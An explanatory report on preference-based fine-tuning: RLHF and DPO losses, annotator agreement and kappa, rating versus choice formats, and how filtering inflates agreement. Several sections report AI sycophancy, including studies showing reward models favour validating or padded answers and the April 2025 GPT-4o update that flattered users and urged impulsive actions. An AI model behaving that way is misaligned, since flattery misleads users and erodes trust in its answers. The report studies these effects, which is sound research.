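# Human data quality in preference-based fine-tuning: how reliable annotators are, what their errors cost, and whether labelling is under-funded

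## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. The model has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it wide knowledge but little tendency to do what a user asks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this in later training stages, called post-training. A computer can check whether a sum is correct or a program works, but it has no such test for tact or clarity, so developers collect human judgements of those qualities.

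The best-known way to use those judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form for chat models comes from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as annotators (people who judge model outputs) and tuned the language model GPT-3 on their work. The annotators then preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original model with 175 billion parameters.

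### From one comparison to a tuned model

A user has heard that garlic is a great natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. A language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt give two different answers. One is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The other is a plain endorsement of garlic as perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics. An annotator marks the first as better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair. Jurafsky and Martin adapt this example from an Anthropic dataset.

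The record doesn't include the annotator's reasons. The annotator may have preferred the first answer because it was more cautious, because it was shorter, or because it contained a joke. Anthropic told its annotators to choose the more helpful and honest response, but largely left them to their own intuitions about what counts as helpful, according to its paper on the data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Both answers may also be wrong. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen.

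From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They usually start from an existing language model and replace its final layer, the part that predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

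Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

Nobody observes these scores directly. Training finds them by adjusting the reward model until the choices that annotators made come out as probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

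loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model scores the cautious garlic answer one point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but those pairs are far from independent. When the team shuffled them in with pairs from other prompts, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping each ranking's pairs together in one training step solved the problem. The team also split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the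 time and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time.

The last step tunes the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator reads these answers. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that training maximises the average of:

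r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it was before this step. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and an unrestrained policy would drift away from such text.

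### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues then showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses an answer's reward through the policy: β × log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

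loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference model and lowers the probability of the rejected one. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the cautious garlic answer and halves the probability of the endorsement. With β at 0.1, the difference becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

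DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than RLHF, but it has no separate reward model to inspect, which makes biases in the labels harder to detect (Zhao, 2026, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University). The DPO loss and the reward-model loss used in RLHF both make the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. This is efficient when the labels are right, but mislabelled pairs often fall into this group, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*.

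Both methods also rely on the Bradley-Terry formula's assumption that each answer has one score, the same for everyone. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the cautious garlic answer, the formula fits a gap of 1 between the two answers' scores. It fits the same gap whether the other 27 were careless, read the question differently, or wanted a more encouraging reply. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert adds that people's preferences drift over time, depend on framing, and can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce a circle. Lambert still regards the formula as a useful approximation, and it remains the usual choice.

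### Four meanings of data quality

A preference dataset can be good in one respect and poor in another, and the phrase "data quality" covers at least four of them.

Correctness means that the labels match a trusted answer. For the garlic pair, that might be a physician's considered verdict. Wang and colleagues build their mathematics on this idea, assuming that every pair has a true preference and that label noise flips it with some probability. They cite earlier work estimating that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy. Any such figure depends on somebody knowing the true label. That is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, but much less so for one of Lambert's examples, in which two models each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and the audience has to pick the better one.

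Consistency means that a second annotator, or the same annotator a month later, gives the same label. Researchers can measure it by having the judgement repeated, without a trusted answer to compare against.

Validity means that the labels measure what the developer set out to measure. If annotators all chose the first garlic answer for its joke, they would agree with one another, but their labels would record a taste for jokes rather than a judgement of helpfulness and honesty. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench* that annotators can agree because they all respond to the same surface cue. They tested validity more directly by having a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asking practising attorneys to judge them. The attorneys' pairwise choices matched the intended order closely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908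 (1 is a perfect match). When attorneys scored the answers against written criteria, the correlation was 0.150. These results depend on how well the three levels were constructed, and one senior attorney had reviewed them for realism.

Coverage means that the prompts and annotators are representative of the intended use. More than 96% of the dataset of Ouyang and colleagues was in English, and most prompts came from users of an OpenAI web interface for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. Even a physician's flawless labels on cold remedies would be little use for training a model to write poems.

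### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency between people is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. For Ouyang and colleagues it was 72.6%. That looks closer to perfection than it is, because two people who flip coins will also agree on half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

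If two annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.50, because by chance they would both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa also depends on how evenly the choices split. If both annotators picked the left-hand answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 73 matches would give a kappa of only 0.16.

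Neither number measures accuracy. If a true label exists and annotators err independently and equally often, a 73% agreement rate is consistent with each annotator being right about 84% of the time. If they share a bias, they can agree just as often but be right much less often.

### Who does the judging

The early papers relied on small groups of annotators. In Anthropic's 2022 work, roughly 20 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic conjectured that good writers would also be good judges, so it assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on how often they agreed. OpenAI found its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used a screening test to select them.

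According to Lambert, as of 2026 professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, usually through vendors that recruit and manage them. For specialised subjects, developers want experts, such as the attorneys in the study by Yang and colleagues. Ordinary users also contribute. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, and the public site Arena relies on such votes. Depending on the product, a company may train on its users' choices or only use them to evaluate models.

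Developers also cannot buy one dataset and reuse it indefinitely. Models write differently, and preference labels help most when they are on-policy, meaning the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. Public evidence on annotator reliability therefore comes from a few research datasets, several of them years old, and may not describe what the leading laboratories buy today.

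### Preference labels among other training signals

Preference labels are now one of several training signals used in post-training. The online edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to imitate. They then tune it on preferences, which mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest kind is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and code, where a program supplies the reward. Developers often combine these methods. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used both checkable problems and reward models trained on preferences.

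When a task has checkable answers, developers can create preference pairs without an annotator. They can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. They can also ask for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then pair a response that follows the rule with one that does not. A language model can also choose the preferred response in place of an annotator, which is known as AI feedback.

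When no program can check an answer, the main alternative to a preference label is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score the answer. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two methods of generating rubrics automatically by tuning the same 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts with each method's rubrics. It then tested the resulting models on 500 other prompts, using rubrics written by experts. One method's rubrics led to better scores at every point measured. The experts wrote the test criteria instead of choosing between answers. Lambert reports a similar shift elsewhere, with much human effort now going into writing prompts and devising tasks at the edge of what models can do.

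The case for collecting comparisons rests on the belief, stated by Lambert, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plausible for a cold remedy or a short poem, but it may not hold for a legal analysis or a long proof. The harm that wrong labels do to the trained model also raises the question of whether developers put too little money and attention into labelling compared with their work on the models themselves.

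## What annotators are asked, and how the question shapes the answer

Before an annotator sees a preference pair, the developer has decided where the prompt comes from, which models write the answers, how the annotator may respond and what the instructions say. All of these decisions affect the labels, but researchers have tested some much more carefully than others.

### Prompts and candidate answers

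Prompts can come from annotators, from a product's users, or from a list the developer prepares. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 paper, wrote prompts while playing the part of a user. Visitors to Arena ask their own questions.

The mix of prompts affects what a model learns even when every label is right. If most users in a dataset make true claims, annotators will rightly favour answers that agree with the user, and the model may learn to agree with users in general, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

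The answers annotators choose between also limit what their labels can record. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that addresses their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, annotators' choices will never reveal that difference in preference.

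To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries and asked them to pick a favourite from answers written to reflect different values. They also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of human preferences. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, with some randomness in the choice of each word, the set included an answer with traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Training on sets made this way by one model also taught a range of values better than training on answers from all 21. A language model classified the values in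 the answers, and it classified the hand-written ones correctly 80% to 91% of the time.

Developers who want variety also want on-policy answers, and the two aims can conflict. A reward model has to rank the answers that the policy writes, and a choice between two other models' answers may depend on differences that never appear in the policy's own. Lambert cites research in which on-policy data was particularly important for RLHF, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". His other evidence is indirect. The developers of early Claude models and of Llama 2 trained in repeated rounds, and Llama 2's data collection had 14 stages. On-policy answers can also be so alike that a choice between them means little. ChatGPT, for example, once offered Lambert two answers with very similar content. Zhang and colleagues' method partly resolves the conflict, because one model still writes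 all the answers, although under an instruction that ordinary users wouldn't give.

### Choices, ratings and checklists

An annotator can choose between answers, rate each one on a scale, or check each one against a list of criteria. Some developers combine the first two by asking how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that Anthropic then trained only on which answer was preferred and discarded the strength of the preference.

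Some formats yield more information than others. In PRISM, a dataset of judgements from 1,500 people, participants rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider hid the underlying scores of 1 to 100 so that the numbers wouldn't anchor their judgement, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Four answers make six pairs, and these ratings can order all six and show the size of each gap. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, annotators only pick the best of four. That leaves the order of the other three unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, so only three of the six pairs get a label.

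Developers usually train on choices between answers, partly because they believe people choose more reliably than they rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science, trained them for an hour, and gave them 720 prompts from HH-RLHF with two answers each. Each item went to two students, who judged it in both formats at different times. In one format, they rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and stated how much better it was.

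Agreement between students was similar for ratings and direct choices. After Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into choices, two students agreed on 54% of items, compared with 59% for direct choices. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices. But a student's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same student's ratings only 60% of the time. Strong disagreements also fell mostly on different items in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter.

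Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. No student repeated the same format, however, so some of the mismatches may come from students changing their minds. An older result also suggests that format affects the answer. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers either one at a time or two side by side. The two formats gave inconsistent orderings on 58% of 500 comparisons, even though both used a scale from 1 to 7.

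*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared choices with ratings for experts' aesthetic judgements and found that individual experts agreed more closely with the group when they made choices. The rank correlation between an individual expert and the group ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with choices and from 0.714 to 0.870 with ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Choices remove that source of disagreement. However, these correlations describe whole rankings, and choices may not have an advantage on single pairs like those Dsouza and Kovatchev studied.

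Pairwise choices also have drawbacks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper, argues that they tend to favour assertive answers and flatten differences of opinion, and recommends collecting several kinds of feedback. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev merged their ratings and choices, overall agreement stayed the same. That result is more disappointing for a developer who wants one firm label per pair than for one who wants to preserve the range of opinion.

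Another proposal keeps the choice and tries to recover its strength. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, would show the annotator two labelled pairs and ask which of the two preferences is stronger. Training then demands a larger lead for the stronger one:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − m)

Here m is the lead the model currently gives the preferred answer in the weaker pair. With m at 1, a lead of 1 produces a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps widening the gap. Models trained this way wrote better answers than those trained with ordinary DPO. But the labels came from language models, so the experiments don't show whether people can answer such a question reliably.

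Annotators may not judge each item on a checklist separately, so checklists may be less objective than they look. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark answers for ten kinds of error. They included answers that the model had written for a different prompt, which were irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers still marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction too. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an overall impression first, which then influences their other judgements. They suggest that precise instructions, examples and training would help somewhat. Expertise alone may not be enough. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, attorneys' scores against written criteria matched the intended quality levels far less well than their choices did.

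The developer must also decide whether to allow ties. An even number of points on the scale, as in Anthropic's early work, rules them out. An annotator who sees no difference then has to pick an answer, and the record looks the same as a real preference. Arena allows ties, as did Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose students chose neither answer 20% of the time. Annotators use the option unevenly. Tie rates in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Part of the correlation may arise because a tie cannot match a consensus that has a winner.

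### Who judges, and on what instructions

People who write a prompt know what they wanted from it, but they may also favour answers that agree with them. Lambert asks whether somebody else should choose between the answers, to avoid sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth). He credits the question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. A separate judge makes long conversations difficult to collect, because the next turn must wait for the judgement.

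Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They had a language model grade how far each answer in three datasets validated the user. They then took the share of pairs in which annotators chose the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which annotators chose the less validating one. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. In both datasets, people judge answers to their own prompts, so authorship alone can't explain the contrast. The people, prompts and candidate answers differed, and so did the setting. Arena visitors vote in an open contest between models, while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values.

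Instructions to annotators range from a single word to a long manual. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked for judgements of "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. According to Lambert, commercial projects use detailed documents that set out priorities and special cases, and spend part of the first weeks of a contract on calibration. Even then, annotators can interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

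People's general statements about what they value are a poor guide to what they weigh in a particular case. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the reasons annotators gave for specific choices in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, with what PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave in general. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the general statements but only 3.6% of the reasons. For fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%. Directness was more common in the reasons, at 14.2% compared with 8.3% of the general statements. The people and their tasks also differed, so the form of the question doesn't explain all of these differences. Still, a developer who writes instructions from general principles may ask annotators to weigh qualities that rarely separate the two answers they are comparing.

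### Time and help

Comparing two long answers is tiring, and annotators who hurry are likely to rely on what they can see at a glance. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface designed to make the comparison easier. It uses the language model GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. It then fades the claims that are less relevant to the question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the full text.

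Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people online, who each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. DxHF raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% and added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison. Among participants who had expressed some uncertainty, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

Accuracy here means matching the choice recorded in HH-RLHF, and that choice may be wrong. The study used only ten conversations, and Shi and colleagues excluded questions that required specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 words. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. In a second study with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the fading, which are small differences for so few participants.

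The interface suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone or style. One participant warned that an annotator could analyse the claims but miss the overall impression. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model behind the highlighting could introduce its own bias. Lambert writes that the effects of smaller interface changes are not well studied.

### Features that win without making an answer better

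*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* analysed six widely studied datasets and found that five to ten visible features, such as the use of several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in annotators' choices. Headers may make an answer easier to use, so this finding doesn't prove bias. To find out whether annotators reward a feature for its own sake, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

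Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect people's judgements of answers. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs.

On these controlled pairs, people leaned slightly against the added features. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. For lists, however, people's choices were close to those of reward models, which preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

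To find the source of the models' leanings, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train those reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. Given the results on the controlled pairs, padding probably sways people less than such raw data might suggest. A long answer may win because it contains more useful material, and a reward model can then learn to favour length itself. Lambert regards length and formatting as easier to detect and correct during training than sycophancy.

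A confident tone is harder to deal with because it affects whether annotators notice mistakes. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving then-current models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, then collecting judgements of 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

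Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may simply sound more assured. They separately estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who collects only overall scores may therefore learn little about accuracy.

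The best-known early evidence on sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Using those features, they predicted which answer the annotator had chosen in new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, though, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

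Sharma and colleagues also tested people, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a sycophantic one that persuasively endorsed it. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe, because the team had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its appeal to a reward model. The results still suggest that having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers would not remove the problem when that person can't check the facts.

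Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 and distinguished between appropriate and inappropriate agreement. Across all claims, they found only a weak preference for validating answers:

| Dataset | Annotators | Chosen answer more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
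| Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People recruited in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this preference for validation was harmless. In HH-RLHF, for example, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is the right response. As claims became more consequential, the preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. These results weaken the idea that annotators simply like flattery, but they leave a concern about particular settings, above all Arena, where users judge answers to their own mistaken claims.

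Labels can also record a preference accurately and still be unsuitable for training. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the features that drive choices without naming them in advance. They applied it to Arena and found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance.

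### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down make a different judgement from annotators who compare two answers. They rate a single answer to their own prompt, without seeing an alternative or being told what to reward. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI added this feedback to the training of an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The company withdrew the update within days and explained its sycophancy in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

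OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

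OpenAI's review before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy either. The company released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. If users reward agreement during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too.

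OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

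It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without that signal. The company still considers the data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first post, OpenAI emphasised that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

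## How often annotators agree

Most published agreement rates for preference labels lie between 60% and 80%, but the studies compare different groups of people. Ouyang and colleagues compared OpenAI's contractors with one another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared crowdworkers with Anthropic's own researchers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained staff with annotators hired from the general public. Test-retest studies instead compare people's choices with their own earlier ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made their choices again after three days.

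*Preference Data* (Lambert) describes Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) report agreement for two of them, mostly after disputed labels were removed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) uses the unfiltered labels from the original HelpSteer2 ratings and from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs.

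Three other projects had narrower aims. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested whether crowdworkers agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *TaP* (2025), people judged 300 items from a dataset that language models had generated and labelled. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas.

| Dataset or study | Year | Who judged | Task | Agreement | Annotators per item |
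|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened contractors | Rank four to nine answers | 72.6% | Compared in pairs |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 2022 | Crowdworkers and researchers | Choose the better answer | About 63% | One crowdworker, then researchers |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers | Choose overall, or by helpfulness or safety alone | 61.65% overall, 69.00% helpfulness, 66.53% safety | Compared in pairs |
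| HelpSteer2 ratings, analysed by Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | US crowdworkers | Rate each answer from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref, analysed by Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | Experts and crowdworkers | Choose, with ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Scale AI annotators | Choose and give strength, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered | 3 to 5 |
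| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 2024 | Trained staff and the public | Better, same or worse | 70% | Two groups compared |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Graduate students | Choose, with ties allowed | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 | 2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Specialists and general annotators | Choose and give strength, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.890 filtered | 3 to 5 |
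| *TaP* | 2025 | Human annotators | Compare answers from two models | Nearly 80% | Compared in pairs |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 2026 | Human annotators | Compare research ideas, with ties allowed | 44.0% | Compared in pairs |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | The same people after three days | Choose, with ties allowed | 68.0% | One person, twice |

The kappas and percentages are on different scales, so only figures of the same kind are comparable.

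### Ties and combined judgements

Two annotators have more ways to differ when they can declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the rest, only one of them declared a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained staff and public annotators agreed on 70% of 209 pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. The students recruited by Dsouza and Kovatchev contradicted each other more often, on 19% of items.

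Outright contradictions between annotators matter more than the exact agreement rate if the developer discards ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref labels, about 26% of which were ties, and left the tied pairs out of both training and testing. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia let annotators reject both answers as invalid but not call them equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for small differences. Under such a rule, two annotators who see almost no difference between the answers may choose opposite ones.

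Combining several criteria in one choice also lowers agreement. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* agreed on 69.00% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 66.53% when judging safety, but only 61.65% when giving one overall preference. One answer to a dangerous request can be both more helpful and less safe than the other, so annotators giving an overall preference have to decide which quality matters more. The researchers inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements in that sample, compared with under 80% of the combined ones.

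### How filtering raises agreement

The HelpSteer kappas of almost 0.9 cover only the labels that Nvidia kept. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Their raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate.

The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For example, a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three most similar labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The team next averaged the three labels, rounded to a whole number, and dropped pairs with a result of zero, such as one with labels of −1, −1 and 1. That removed 22% of the remaining pairs and raised kappa to 0.878. About 70%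 of the original pairs remained after both steps.

This kind of filtering would raise agreement even if the labels were random. Suppose five annotators flip coins to choose between −1 and 1. At least three coins always match, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement on every pair. With only three annotators, no outlier is dropped, but the rule against zero averages removes every pair on which the coins differ. The raw kappa shows that Nvidia's annotators did much better than coin flips, and it is a better guide than 0.878 to how often a new annotator would agree with them.

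Wang and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure for HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They reached agreement of 0.890 with the zero-average pairs still included, and credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. That figure was calculated after filtering, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, removing the 13% of items on which students disagreed most was enough to raise weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.64.

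The unfiltered figures from Zhang and colleagues are much lower, at 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. They also found that annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

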